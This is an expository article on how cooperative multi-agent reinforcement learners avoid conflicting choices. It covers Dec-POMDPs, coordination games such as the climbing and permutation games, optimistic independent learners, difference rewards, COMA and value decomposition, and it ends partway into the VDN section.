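# How Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learners Avoid Decision Conflicts and Coordinate Their Choices

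## What a decision conflict is and how a learning team is set up

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error to carry out a task together. An agent is anything that observes part of its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a warehouse robot, a drone or a unit in a video game. The agents share one goal, so they have no reason to compete. They can still get in each other's way, because they usually choose at the same moment and don't know what the others are about to do.

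Cooperative navigation, a common test task, shows the problem. Three agents stand on a plane with three targets, and each target needs one agent. *Learning to Advise and Learning from Advice in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2022) uses this task with larger teams on a 15-by-15-metre square. At every time step, each agent picks a target and moves one metre towards it. The makespan is the time the last agent takes to reach its target.

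Suppose an agent starts halfway between two targets, five metres from each, and both it and a teammate head for the left one. After four steps, the agent gives way and turns round. The right-hand target is now nine metres away, so the agent arrives after 13 steps instead of 5. If its teammates needed five steps or fewer, those four steps in the wrong direction have raised the makespan from 5 to 13. If neither agent ever gives way, one target stays empty and the attempt fails.

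### The parts of a learning team

An agent's policy is a rule that takes what the agent has observed and returns an action, or a probability for each action. After each step, the environment returns a reward, a single number that rates what just happened. For the navigation task, Jin and colleagues combined a small penalty for each time step, a bonus for cooperation and a conflict penalty 45 times as large as the step penalty. An episode lasts at most 30 steps, so one conflict penalty is larger than all the step penalties in an episode combined.

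Agents learn to maximise the return, which adds up the rewards from now on and gives later ones less weight:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. A Q-value is the return to expect from taking a particular action in a particular situation and following a given policy afterwards. Q-learning, the method behind much of this field, keeps an estimate of each Q-value and corrects it a little after every step:

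$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl(r + \gamma \max_{b} Q_{\text{old}}(s',b)\bigr)$$

The new estimate is a weighted average of the old estimate and a newer one, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action $b$ in the next situation $s'$. The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the newer one. An agent acts greedily if it always takes the action with the highest Q-value. Policy gradient methods instead adjust the probabilities in the policy directly, raising those of actions that led to high returns.

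With several agents, the reward depends on the joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$, the combination of all the agents' actions at one time step. The value of one agent's action therefore depends on what the others do. For example, heading for the left target is a good action if no other agent is going there and a poor one otherwise.

The standard model of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gives its ingredients: a set of agents, a set of states of the world, a set of actions for each agent, the probability of each next state given the current state and the joint action, one reward function for the whole team, and a set of observations for each agent with their probabilities. A time limit or a discount factor completes it. Each agent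 receives only its own observations, so its policy can use only its own history $h_i$ of actions and observations. The probability of a joint action is then a plain product:

$$\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \prod_{i} \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$$

Policies that combine in this way are independent policies: each agent draws its action without seeing what the others draw at that step.

Finding the best set of policies in a Dec-POMDP is very hard in the worst case. Even in a tiny problem with two actions, two possible observations and five time steps, an agent can face 31 observation histories, which allows $2^{31}$ deterministic policies, about two billion. Two agents together have more than $10^{18}$ combinations. In general, according to Amato, the time needed for an exact solution grows essentially doubly exponentially, whereas polynomial time is enough for one decision-maker who observes the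 full state. In practice, researchers use learned approximations instead.

Most of them also allow more information to be used during training than afterwards. In centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE), training usually runs in a simulator, and the learning algorithm may use any information available there, including the true state and the observations and policies of all agents. After training, each agent acts on its own history alone. Amato describes CTDE as the most common arrangement. Alternatively, the agents can learn separately throughout, or a central controller can continue to choose every agent's actions after training.

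CTDE is often combined with parameter sharing, in which all agents use the same network weights. Every agent's experience trains the same network, which saves memory and data. The agents can still behave differently, but only because their inputs differ, either because they stand in different places or because the designer adds an agent number to the input. Jin and colleagues' navigation agents share one policy, although each agent must pick a different target.

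### A definition of conflict, and what it misses

Jin and colleagues define a decision conflict for tasks in which all agents choose from the same list of actions, such as the same list of targets. Agents $i$ and $j$ are in conflict in state $s$ when

$$\arg\max_{c}\, \pi_i(a_i = c \mid s) = \arg\max_{c}\, \pi_j(a_j = c \mid s)$$

In words, the action that agent $i$ is most likely to take is also the one that agent $j$ is most likely to take.

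The definition concerns the agents' favourite choices, which can differ from what they actually do. If two agents each choose the left of two targets with probability 0.6, they are in conflict by the formula, and they collide 52% of the time. If one instead favours the right target with probability 0.6, they are not in conflict by the formula, but they still collide 48% of the time. The definition is a good guide to the agents' actual choices only when their policies are close to certain or they act greedily. Jin and colleagues' trained agents act greedily, so their favourites and choices coincide in the tests.

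One can also count the choices themselves. Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026), in *Coordination Matters*, do this in STAT, a simulated environment in which agents pick tasks scattered over a grid, travel to them and carry them out. If $n_t(j)$ agents select task $j$ at time $t$, the number of conflicts is the number of tasks with more than one taker:

$$K_t = \sum_j \mathbf{1}[n_t(j) > 1]$$

When several agents pick the same task, the nearest one keeps it and the others stand idle for that step. Three agents that pick the same task therefore produce one conflict and two idle agents. Cardei and colleagues report idleness separately because the number of conflicts doesn't show how many agents each conflict leaves idle.

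### Choosing differently, acting together, keeping out of the way

Both measures suit tasks in which agents must choose differently. Navigation and STAT are of this type, and a conflict there is a duplicate.

Other tasks require agents to act together. In level-based foraging, a widely used grid-world benchmark, each agent and each piece of food has a level, and agents can collect a piece only if their combined levels at least match the food's (*An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, 2025). Here agents need to make the same choice, and a conflict occurs when they don't. Cardei and colleagues record a synchronisation failure when the agents next to a piece of food are jointly strong enough to lift it, but too few of them choose to lift at that step.

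Agents must also keep out of each other's way. The usual example is the multi-robot warehouse, where robots carry requested shelves to workstations through shared aisles and can block each other even when their errands are different. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) introduced a version in which each robot observes only the 3 by 3 patch of grid around it, and the team receives no reward until a shelf arrives.

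These demands can overlap. In *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022) built a small game called Bridge, in which two agents start at opposite ends of a bridge and each must reach the other's starting point. The agents cannot share a cell or swap places, so if both step onto the bridge, they are stuck. One has to wait while the other crosses. To avoid blocking each other, the agents must therefore make different choices, with "wait" and "go" in place of two targets.

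### The permutation game

To study the demand for different choices in its barest form, Fu and colleagues use the permutation game. There are $n$ agents and $n$ actions, and the game lasts one step. The team receives a reward of 1 if all agents choose different actions and 0 otherwise. With two agents it is the XOR game, after the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Its rewards fit in a small table:

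| | Agent 2 picks action 1 | Agent 2 picks action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 picks action 1** | 0 | 1 |
| **Agent 1 picks action 2** | 1 | 0 |

The rules are simple, but agents that choose at random rarely succeed. Of the $n^n$ joint actions, only the $n!$ that give each agent a different action are rewarded, so random choice succeeds with probability $n!/n^n$.

| Agents | Joint actions | Rewarded | Chance of success |
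|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 27 | 6 | 22% |
| 4 | 256 | 24 | 9.4% |
| 7 | 823,543 | 5,040 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 10,000,000,000 | 3,628,800 | 0.04% |

In large teams, each extra agent cuts the chance of success to a little over a third of what it was. Ten agents succeed about once in 2,750 attempts, and they learn almost nothing from the failures because the reward is zero whether they make nine different choices or all make the same one.

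Agents can often choose the same target even when there are more targets than agents. One of the STAT set-ups, for example, has 5 agents and 12 tasks. If all five agents choose at random at the start, they all pick different tasks only 38% of the time.

The permutation game is harder than navigation in some ways. In navigation, agents can correct a bad choice at the next step, and their positions give them a reason to prefer different targets. The game offers neither aid, so it tests directly whether a learning method can get agents to make different choices at all. Fu and colleagues also proved theorems about which methods can and cannot solve it.

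### Why one central learner is no easy way out

An obvious response is to treat the team as a single agent. One learner observes everything, keeps a Q-value for each joint action and assigns each agent its action. In principle, this eliminates duplicates because a single decision covers every agent.

The obstacle is the number of joint actions. Eight agents with six actions each have $6^8$ joint actions, about 1.7 million, and a ninth agent raises the number to about 10 million. A table needs a separate entry for each joint action in each state, and the Q-learning update above has to find the maximum over all joint actions at every step. At the first decision in STAT, 5 agents and 12 tasks allow 248,832 joint assignments, and the configuration with 9 agents and 25 tasks allows 3.8 trillion. Tan noted this exponential growth in early experiments with learning hunters and prey, as *Does Centralized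 Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (2026) recounts.

Another objection to a central controller is that it needs fast, reliable communication while the team is working, because at each step it has to receive every agent's observations and send back orders. This might be possible in a warehouse but difficult for drones with a poor radio link.

Central control can still work, but not by learning a separate value for every joint action. Amato gives the example of AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft and controls all its units with one central agent. It generates the parts of its decision one after another, so it doesn't have to list the joint actions. A matching algorithm can also assign agents to targets without listing them, if the score for every agent-target pair is known.

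### Finding a good joint choice and agreeing on one

Even unlimited memory would not remove the whole problem if the agents still chose separately. Buşoniu, Babuška and De Schutter (2008), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show why with two robots that approach an obstacle side by side and want to stay in formation. Each can go left, straight on or right. Both robots know the correct Q-value of every joint action:

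| | Robot 2 left | Robot 2 straight | Robot 2 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 left** | 10 | −5 | 0 |
| **Robot 1 straight** | −5 | −10 | −5 |
| **Robot 1 right** | −10 | −5 | 10 |

Going left together and going right together are equally good. When each robot works out the best result it could get from each of its own actions, left and right tie at 10. If each robot breaks the tie at random, they pick different sides half the time, and then they either break formation, for a value of 0, or collide, for −10. The average over the four equally likely outcomes is 2.5, a quarter of what they would get by choosing the same side, even though the Q-values are correct. Buşoniu and colleagues conclude that coordination is typically a matter of breaking ties consistently.

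The permutation game is the extreme case of this. Every action of every agent belongs to some rewarded joint action, so an agent that knows the joint Q-values perfectly finds all $n$ of its actions tied at 1. Random tie-breaking then gives a success rate of $n!/n^n$, the same as if the agents knew nothing. Ten agents would still need a way to settle on the same one of 3.6 million equally good arrangements. A convention fixed in advance, such as "agent 1 takes action 1, agent 2 takes action 2", would solve this immediately, provided each agent knows its own number.

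Finding a good joint choice is a separate difficulty that can arise even when there is no tie to break. *Learning Task Embeddings for Teamwork Adaptation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) includes a task in which two agents must push a box together. Some versions give a penalty of 0.01 for an unsuccessful push. Once both agents are at the box, pushing together is clearly best, and they don't need a convention about who does what. But they first have to discover this, and an agent that pushes while its partner is elsewhere receives only the penalty, so its early experience discourages the action that the best joint choice requires.

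## Why agents that learn side by side settle on poor joint choices

The simplest way to train a team is independent Q-learning. Each agent keeps Q-values for its own actions only, updates them with the usual Q-learning rule and treats its teammates as part of the environment. This saves a great deal of memory. *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012) gives the example of seven agents with six actions each, which together store only 42 values per state instead of one for every joint action.

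The drawback is that each value mixes together many different situations. In a one-step game with reward $R$, the value that agent $i$ learns for an action is an average over whatever its teammates happen to do:

$$Q_i(a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i})\, R(a_i, a_{-i})$$

Here $a_{-i}$ is the combination of the other agents' actions and $\pi_{-i}(a_{-i})$ is its probability. Most problems in independent learning come from this average.

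### The moving target

In tasks with several states, teammates also affect where an agent's action leads. Yamaguchi (2025), in *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, writes the transition probabilities that agent $i$ faces at time $t$ in training as

$$P_i^t(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} P(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}) \prod_{j \neq i} \pi_j^t(a_j \mid s)$$

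The environment's own probabilities $P$ stay the same, but the teammates' policies change over time, as the index $t$ indicates. Each time a teammate learns something, the environment changes from agent $i$'s point of view, a problem called non-stationarity. For example, a warehouse robot may correctly learn that an aisle is free, and then a teammate starts using it.

A single Q-learner provably learns the correct values if it stores each one separately, keeps trying every action in every state and lowers its learning rate at a suitable pace. Buşoniu and colleagues note that such guarantees no longer hold when the environment is non-stationary. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) says that an agent may treat its teammates as part of the environment while their policies are frozen, but not while those policies are all changing.

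Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, proved that independent learners almost surely reach an equilibrium in repeated one-step games with a shared reward, provided exploration decreases in the right way. An equilibrium is a joint action that no agent can improve by changing only its own part, so it may not be the best joint action. According to Amato, it is an open question which assumptions guarantee convergence at all in longer tasks.

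Exploration can change the reward an agent receives for the same action, even when no agent's policy has changed. If each of $n$ agents takes a random action with probability $\varepsilon$, at least one of them does so with probability $1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is 19% for two agents and 65% for ten. The other agents observe only an unexpected reward, so they can't tell whether it came from a random action, a new policy, or noise in the environment.

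Deep Q-learning adds another complication because it usually trains on random samples of past experience from a replay buffer. An old sample records what an action led to with teammates who have since changed, and agents that sample separately also learn from different moments. According to Amato, early deep independent learners did better without the buffer. One simple fix is for all agents to sample the same episodes and time steps, which they can do without communicating if their random-number generators share a seed.

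Yamaguchi tested independent Q-learning in grid worlds where every agent had to reach the same goal cell. Success was high only in small, sparsely populated grids, and it fell towards zero as the density of agents rose. Yamaguchi attributes this drop to drifting transition probabilities, but the evidence is indirect. Yamaguchi measured drift by the variance of the learning error, which congestion can also raise, and a crowded grid with one goal is hard even without drift. The agents also shared network weights, with an agent number as part of the input. Without that number, the error variance stayed low but the agents didn't coordinate well at any grid size or density, which suggests that stable learning doesn't guarantee coordination.

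Independent learners can make some progress even in a large team. Matignon and colleagues simulated a surface of 270 actuators that had to push an object to a goal. After 300 trials, independent Q-learners needed about 20 steps, though their policies remained unstable. The best possible policy without random errors needed three. At most 16 actuators could affect the object at once, and Matignon and colleagues argue that difficulty depends more on how many agents interact than on how many there are.

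### Two good solutions

In Buşoniu and colleagues' example, two robots with correct joint Q-values could still fail to pass an obstacle on the same side, because two solutions were equally good. Independent learners have less information than those robots, but they often break such ties by accident.

Claus and Boutilier studied a game with two actions, in which a pair of agents receives a reward of 10 for matching choices and 0 otherwise. While both agents choose at random, each action has an expected reward of 5. Chance soon makes one action look slightly better to one agent, which then chooses it more often. This raises the expected reward of the matching action for its partner, and the imbalance grows. The pairs coordinated quickly, settling on each of the two solutions in about half of the trials. Agents that saw each other's actions and learned joint Q-values did only somewhat better.

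Independent Q-learners find a best joint action reliably only with the right amount of exploration. Matignon and colleagues tested them on the penalty game, which has two best joint actions worth 10, a penalty of 100 if the agents aim for different ones, and a safe joint action worth 2. The agents' choices became less random as a "temperature" was multiplied by a constant factor after each play, so a factor closer to 1 meant more exploration. With a factor of 0.9, the agents never found a best joint action. With 0.99 they found one in 62% of trials, with 0.997 in 97%, and with 0.998 in only 73%. A designer would have to find the right factor by trial and error.

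Agents that learn can even coordinate worse than agents that act at random. In *The Coordination Gap* (2026), three independent Q-learners played a repeated game in which they needed to take turns winning. They scored 0.146 on a measure of turn-taking, while random play scored 0.359. An agent that gives way benefits only several rounds later, and the learners did not learn to connect that benefit with giving way. Each agent in this game gains from its own wins, so the result applies only loosely to teams that share a reward.

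Agents can break ties between equally good joint actions by convention instead of by luck. According to Matignon and colleagues, Boutilier proposed in 1996 to restrict in advance what agents may choose in such cases. A simple convention fixes an order of agents and an order of actions. Each agent lists the best joint actions, sorts them by agent 1's action, then by agent 2's and so on, and plays its own part in the first entry. If left comes before right, both robots at the obstacle go left without exchanging a message.

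This works only if the agents have identical lists. If an estimation error makes going right together look worth 10.1 to one robot, that robot goes right because it no longer sees a tie. Independent learners have no joint Q-values, so they can't draw up the list.

### The climbing game

Agents can also miss the best joint action when there is no tie at all. Claus and Boutilier's climbing game is the standard example, and *QSIM* (2026), which presents a method against overestimated Q-values, still uses it as a test. One agent chooses a row, the other a column, and both receive the number in that cell:

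| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Row 2** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Row 3** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best result is clearly 11. But at the start of learning, the column agent chooses more or less at random, so the row agent learns the average of each row:

- Row 1: (11 − 30 + 0) / 3 = −6.3
- Row 2: (−30 + 7 + 6) / 3 = −5.7
- Row 3: (0 + 0 + 5) / 3 = 1.7

Row 1 contains the best result but has the worst average. The column agent is in a similar position, with averages of −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7. Both therefore start by favouring their third action and earn 5.

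Claus and Boutilier observed that while the column agent stays at column 3, the row agent next discovers that row 2 yields 6 and switches. The column agent then discovers that column 2 yields 7 and switches too. The agents stop improving at 7 because if either tries its first action alone, the team receives −30. They can reach 11 only by both switching to their first actions at the same time, which becomes rarer as exploration fades.

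This failure is called relative overgeneralisation. The agents prefer an action that is safe when partners act randomly to one that is best with a coordinated partner. Matignon and colleagues describe the joint action with a reward of 11 as "shadowed" by the one with a reward of 5. A single agent that strays from the first can lower the team's reward by 41 points, while one that strays from the second never takes the reward below 0.

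Row 1 becomes attractive only when the partner chooses column 1 quite reliably. Suppose the column agent chooses column 1 with probability $p$ and divides the rest equally between the other two. Row 1 is then worth $26p - 15$ and row 3 is worth $2.5 - 2.5p$, so row 1 is better only if $p$ exceeds 0.61. A random partner has $p = 0.33$, and the column agent has no reason to raise it while row 1 is rare. In *The Price of Paranoia*, Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026) describe a similar threshold in coordination games, where cooperation collapses once the noise from a partner's learning exceeds it. Making the agents risk-averse only widened the unstable region.

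More accurate value estimates would not help. In *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) computed the values exactly in a small grid world with a risky best position and a safer, poorer one. Agents that maximised the ordinary average return still spent most of their time at the safer position.

### Giving less weight to bad outcomes

Several remedies keep the agents independent but change what they learn from a disappointing reward. Distributed Q-learning, which Lauer and Riedmiller published in 2000, ignores such rewards completely:

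$$Q_i(s,a_i) \leftarrow \max\bigl\{Q_i(s,a_i),\; r + \gamma \max_{b} Q_i(s',b)\bigr\}$$

Each agent assumes that a low reward was its teammate's mistake. In the climbing game, the row agent's values rise to the highest reward in each row (11, 7 and 5) and the column agent's to the highest in each column (11, 7 and 6), so both choose their first action.

This optimism does not resolve ties, since all the best actions end up with the same value. Distributed Q-learning therefore adds a convention in which each agent stores its current choice and replaces it only when another action raises the best value found so far. The first time a pair of agents in the penalty game earns 10, both store the actions they just took. If they later earn 10 with the other optimal pair of actions, they keep their stored choices because the best value has not risen. With this convention, the method provably finds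 an optimal joint policy if the agents see the full state and both rewards and transitions are deterministic.

Hysteretic Q-learning is less extreme. It first computes the error $\delta = r + \gamma \max_b Q_i(s',b) - Q_i(s,a_i)$ and then uses a smaller learning rate for bad news:

$$Q_i(s,a_i) \leftarrow Q_i(s,a_i) + \begin{cases} \alpha\,\delta & \text{if } \delta > 0 \\ \beta\,\delta & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \text{with } \beta < \alpha$$

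Matignon and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.01$ in the climbing game. Against a random partner, a value then settles roughly where the upward and downward corrections balance. For row 1, this means $10(11 - Q) = (Q + 30) + Q$, so $Q$ is about 6.7. Rows 2 and 3 settle at about 4.8 and 4.2, and the three columns at 6.7, 3.3 and 5.2, so both agents now prefer their first action. This result depends on the ratio between the rates. If $\beta$ is 0.05, row 1 settles at −1.6 and row 3 at 2.5, and both agents again prefer their third action.

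Lenient learning makes the optimism temporary. Each combination of state and action has its own temperature $T$, which falls whenever the agent updates that value. The agent ignores a disappointing result with probability

$$1 - e^{-K\,T(s,a_i)}$$

where $K$ is a constant. When $KT$ is 3, it ignores 95% of such results. When $KT$ has fallen to 0.1, it ignores fewer than 10% and learns almost as an ordinary Q-learner would. The idea is to forgive teammates while they are still exploring and to judge actions accurately later, but the designer has to set how fast both leniency and exploration fade.

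### Why optimism fails when rewards are noisy

With all these methods, an agent can mistake a lucky reward for the result of good coordination. Suppose row 2 and column 2 together yield 14 or 0 with equal probability, instead of always yielding 7. The average reward is unchanged, but a distributed Q-learner that receives 14 once keeps that value permanently and prefers it to the 11 available elsewhere. Hysteretic learning reduces this error but does not eliminate it. With learning rates of 0.1 and 0.01 and a partner that always plays column 2, the value of row 2 settles near 12.7, which is still above 11.

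Matignon and colleagues compared five methods with and without such noise. Two of them need a short explanation. WoLF-PHC, short for "win or learn fast policy hill climbing", adjusts action probabilities quickly when an agent is doing worse than its average policy would and slowly when it is doing better. Recursive FMQ, short for "frequency maximum Q-value", keeps both the average value $Q$ of an action and the highest reward $Q_{\max}$ it has brought. It then weights them by $F$, an estimate of how often that highest reward occurs:

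$$E(a) = F(a)\,Q_{\max}(a) + (1 - F(a))\,Q(a)$$

A reward that an action only rarely brings therefore has little effect. The table gives the percentage of trials that ended on a best joint action. A dash marks combinations that Matignon and colleagues did not test.

| Method | Climbing, no noise | Climbing, one noisy reward | Climbing, all rewards noisy | Penalty game, 5 agents, no noise | Penalty game, 5 agents, noisy |
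|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | 16 | – | – | 100 | 10 |
| Distributed Q-learning | 100 | 7 | – | 100 | 0 |
| WoLF-PHC | 0 | – | – | 100 | 1 |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 100 | 82 | 0 | 91 | 56 |
| Recursive FMQ | 100 | 100 | 58 | 97 | 94 |

These figures overstate the performance of methods that depend on a good exploration schedule, because Matignon and colleagues tuned the schedule for each game. They left out lenient learning because it was too hard to tune.

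The best remedy depends on what causes the poor joint choices. For problems without noise, Matignon and colleagues recommend distributed Q-learning, which handles ties, relative overgeneralisation and teammates' exploration. Hysteretic learning also overcomes relative overgeneralisation and tolerates a little noise, but it relies on the exploration schedule to resolve ties and performs poorly when teammates keep exploring. WoLF-PHC handles teammates' exploration well but does not overcome relative overgeneralisation. Recursive FMQ did best overall but works only in one-step games.

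No method reliably found the best solution in a longer game that combined several states, a penalty of 100 for poor coordination, and a safe alternative with a random reward of 14 or 0. Hysteretic learners found it in 39% of trials, independent Q-learners in 12%, and distributed Q-learners in none.

### Optimism with neural networks

Deep Q-learning tends to overestimate action values because its update takes the maximum of several uncertain estimates, which favours those that are too high by chance. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) reports that optimistic updates, which work well in tabular methods, can worsen this overestimation and fail to improve deep Q-learning. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that hysteretic learners still drift towards poor policies when noisy rewards are misleading, while lenient learners have proved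 more robust.

Zhang and colleagues put optimism on a firmer mathematical footing by treating it as a taste for risk. In place of the average over teammates' actions, their agents rank actions by

$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\log \mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{\kappa Q}\bigr]$$

which is close to the average when $\kappa$ is small and approaches the maximum as it grows. In the climbing game with a random partner and $\kappa = 1$, the three rows are worth 9.9, 6.2 and 3.9, so row 1 comes first. This version led the agents to the best position in the grid world. In a task where two agents balance a ball on a table, the gain was small: an average return of 169.2 over ten runs, against 167.9 for hysteretic and 167.1 for independent Q-learning. The independent learners' returns had a standard deviation of 4.1, so the difference in averages is weak evidence, although the optimistic agents' results were steadier.

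Agents can also be optimistic only when choosing which actions to try. *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses separate networks to track the highest returns and steer exploration towards the actions that produced them. Claus and Boutilier had tested a similar idea in the penalty game with agents that could see each other's actions. Pure optimism did badly because the agents could not agree on one of the two best joint actions. When they gave equal weight to an action's best possible result and the result they expected from their partner's past behaviour, they reached a best joint action every time.

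## Credit assignment: telling each agent what its choice contributed

Optimistic learners treat every disappointing reward as a teammate's mistake. Credit assignment methods instead try to give each agent a learning signal that reflects its own contribution to the team's result.

A small game is enough to compare these methods. Two agents each choose target A or target B at the same moment, and the team earns one point for each distinct target chosen. This is the XOR game with one point added to every outcome:

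| | Agent 2 picks A | Agent 2 picks B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 picks A** | 1 | 2 |
| **Agent 1 picks B** | 2 | 1 |

### What a shared reward hides

If both agents choose A, both receive a reward of 1, and neither can tell from this reward that its own choice added nothing. The problem gets worse as the team grows. Suppose ten agents form five pairs, each pair plays the game with its own two targets, and all ten agents receive the total reward. An agent's own choice changes the total by one point, while the other four pairs can change it by four. An agent can choose correctly and still receive a low reward because other pairs collided.

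Even a single learner has to work out which of its earlier actions led to a reward. When agents share a reward, learning also requires working out how much each agent contributed, as Avalos, Reymond and colleagues (2021) point out in *Local Advantage Networks for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Dec-POMDPs*.

One result is the "lazy agent", which *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) describes in teams of two. Once one agent has learned something useful, its teammate's exploration mostly lowers the team's reward, so the teammate learns to do very little. In a football team rewarded for goals, for example, the weaker player's shots lead to fewer goals, so that player learns to stop shooting. Sunehag and colleagues also observed laziness in a centralised learner that chose both agents' actions, so merging the agents into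 one decision-maker does not prevent it.

Laziness can also arise when the task clearly needs two agents. *Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used a grid world where two agents must trigger two switches to open a door. Both agents receive a point for each switch, whoever triggers it. If one agent learns to trigger both, the other can stand still and collect the same two points, and the team loses only time. Counting conflicts would not reveal this failure, because an idle agent never picks its teammate's target.

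### Difference rewards

A difference reward compares what the team earned with what it would have earned if agent $i$ had taken some default action $c_i$ instead:

$$D_i = R(s, \mathbf{a}) - R\bigl(s, (\mathbf{a}_{-i}, c_i)\bigr)$$

In the target game, a natural default is to choose no target. If both agents choose A, the team earns 1, and removing either agent would leave this unchanged, so each has a difference reward of 0. If one of them moves to B, the team earns 2, and removing either agent would reduce this to 1, so each has a difference reward of 1. The same holds in the team of ten, because the other pairs' points appear in both terms and cancel.

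The idea comes from David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) explains that any action by agent $i$ that raises $D_i$ also raises the team's reward, because the subtracted term does not depend on that action.

But even when the difference reward correctly identifies a bad choice, it doesn't determine which agent should yield. Suppose both agents choose A and receive 0. Each would have done better at B if the other had stayed at A, but if both switch, they collide at B and receive 0 again. If each switches with probability $p$, they separate with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most one half. To determine who yields, the agents need something that distinguishes them, such as a convention or different positions.

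Difference rewards require either a simulator that can replay the same moment once for each agent or a learned model of the reward. They also require a default action, which can be hard to choose. If the default in the target game were "go to A", then after a successful split the agent at B would receive 1 and the agent at A would receive 0, although the team needed both. Each agent's ranking of its own two actions would stay the same, but the rewards would no longer measure what each agent contributed.

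### COMA's counterfactual baseline

Foerster and colleagues' method, counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA), obtains a similar signal without extra simulations. It is an actor-critic method, so it trains two networks, an actor that serves as the policy and a critic that estimates the expected return. An action's advantage is how much better it does than expected. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

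COMA's critic is central: during training, it takes in the full state and the joint action. To judge agent $i$, COMA holds the other agents' actions fixed and subtracts the average value over everything agent $i$ might have done, weighted by its own policy:

$$A_i(s,\mathbf{a}) = Q(s,\mathbf{a}) - \sum_{b} \pi_i(b \mid h_i)\, Q\bigl(s, (\mathbf{a}_{-i}, b)\bigr)$$

Suppose both agents in the target game choose at random and both pick A. With agent 2 fixed at A, the team would receive 1 if agent 1 picked A and 2 if it picked B, an average of 1.5. Agent 1's advantage is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. Agent 2's is also −0.5, so the symmetry remains. If both agents instead pick A with probability 0.99, a collision at A gives each an advantage of only −0.01, and most episodes do little to move the team out of its conflict.

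The critic takes the other agents' actions as input and returns one value for each action available to the agent it evaluates. With eight agents and six actions each, it needs six outputs instead of 1.7 million, one for each joint action.

Foerster and colleagues proved that subtracting this average leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged, so COMA removes noise from the signal without changing the direction in which the agents learn on average. When both agents in the target game choose at random, the expected gradient is zero, because choosing A has an advantage of −0.5 when the partner is at A and +0.5 when the partner is at B, and the two cases are equally likely. The first step towards a split therefore has to come from chance or from a difference between the agents.

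Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in StarCraft, with one agent for each unit. The agents could see only as far as they could shoot, and all received the same reward, based on damage dealt and taken, with bonuses for kills and for winning. The experiment compared COMA with independent actor-critics, whose critics used only local information, and with two central critics that lacked the counterfactual baseline. "Central V" learned only the value of the state, while "central QV" used the same kind of critic as COMA but subtracted the state's value. Each method had 35 training runs. The table gives average win rates in percent.

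| Battle | Better independent critic | Central V | Central QV | COMA | Hand-written rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 56 | 83 | 83 | 87 | 35 |
| 5 marines | 63 | 67 | 71 | 81 | 66 |
| 5 wraiths | 57 | 65 | 76 | 82 | 70 |
| 2 dragoons, 3 zealots | 27 | 36 | 39 | 47 | 63 |

Comparing COMA with central QV isolates the effect of the counterfactual baseline, which added 4 to 10 percentage points. The two methods' 95% confidence intervals overlap in three of the four battles, but COMA scored higher in all four. In three battles, moving from independent critics to central QV improved results more than adding the baseline did. In the mixed battle, COMA still did worse than a simple rule under which units advance and concentrate their fire.

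COMA did not keep its lead in later tests. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) compares several methods on SMAC, a set of 14 battles in StarCraft II. Even independent Q-learning clearly outperformed COMA, despite COMA's cleaner learning signal. Rashid and colleagues attribute this to efficiency, because Q-learning methods can reuse old experience, whereas COMA learns only from fresh episodes and so has less data to learn from.

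### Splitting the team's value: VDN and QMIX

Value decomposition approaches credit differently. Instead of calculating what each agent contributed, it trains one value function per agent and requires them to add up, or combine in some other fixed way, to the team's Q-value. Sunehag and colleagues' value-decomposition networks (VDN) use a plain sum:

$$Q_{\text{tot}}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = \sum_i Q_i(h_i, a_i)$$

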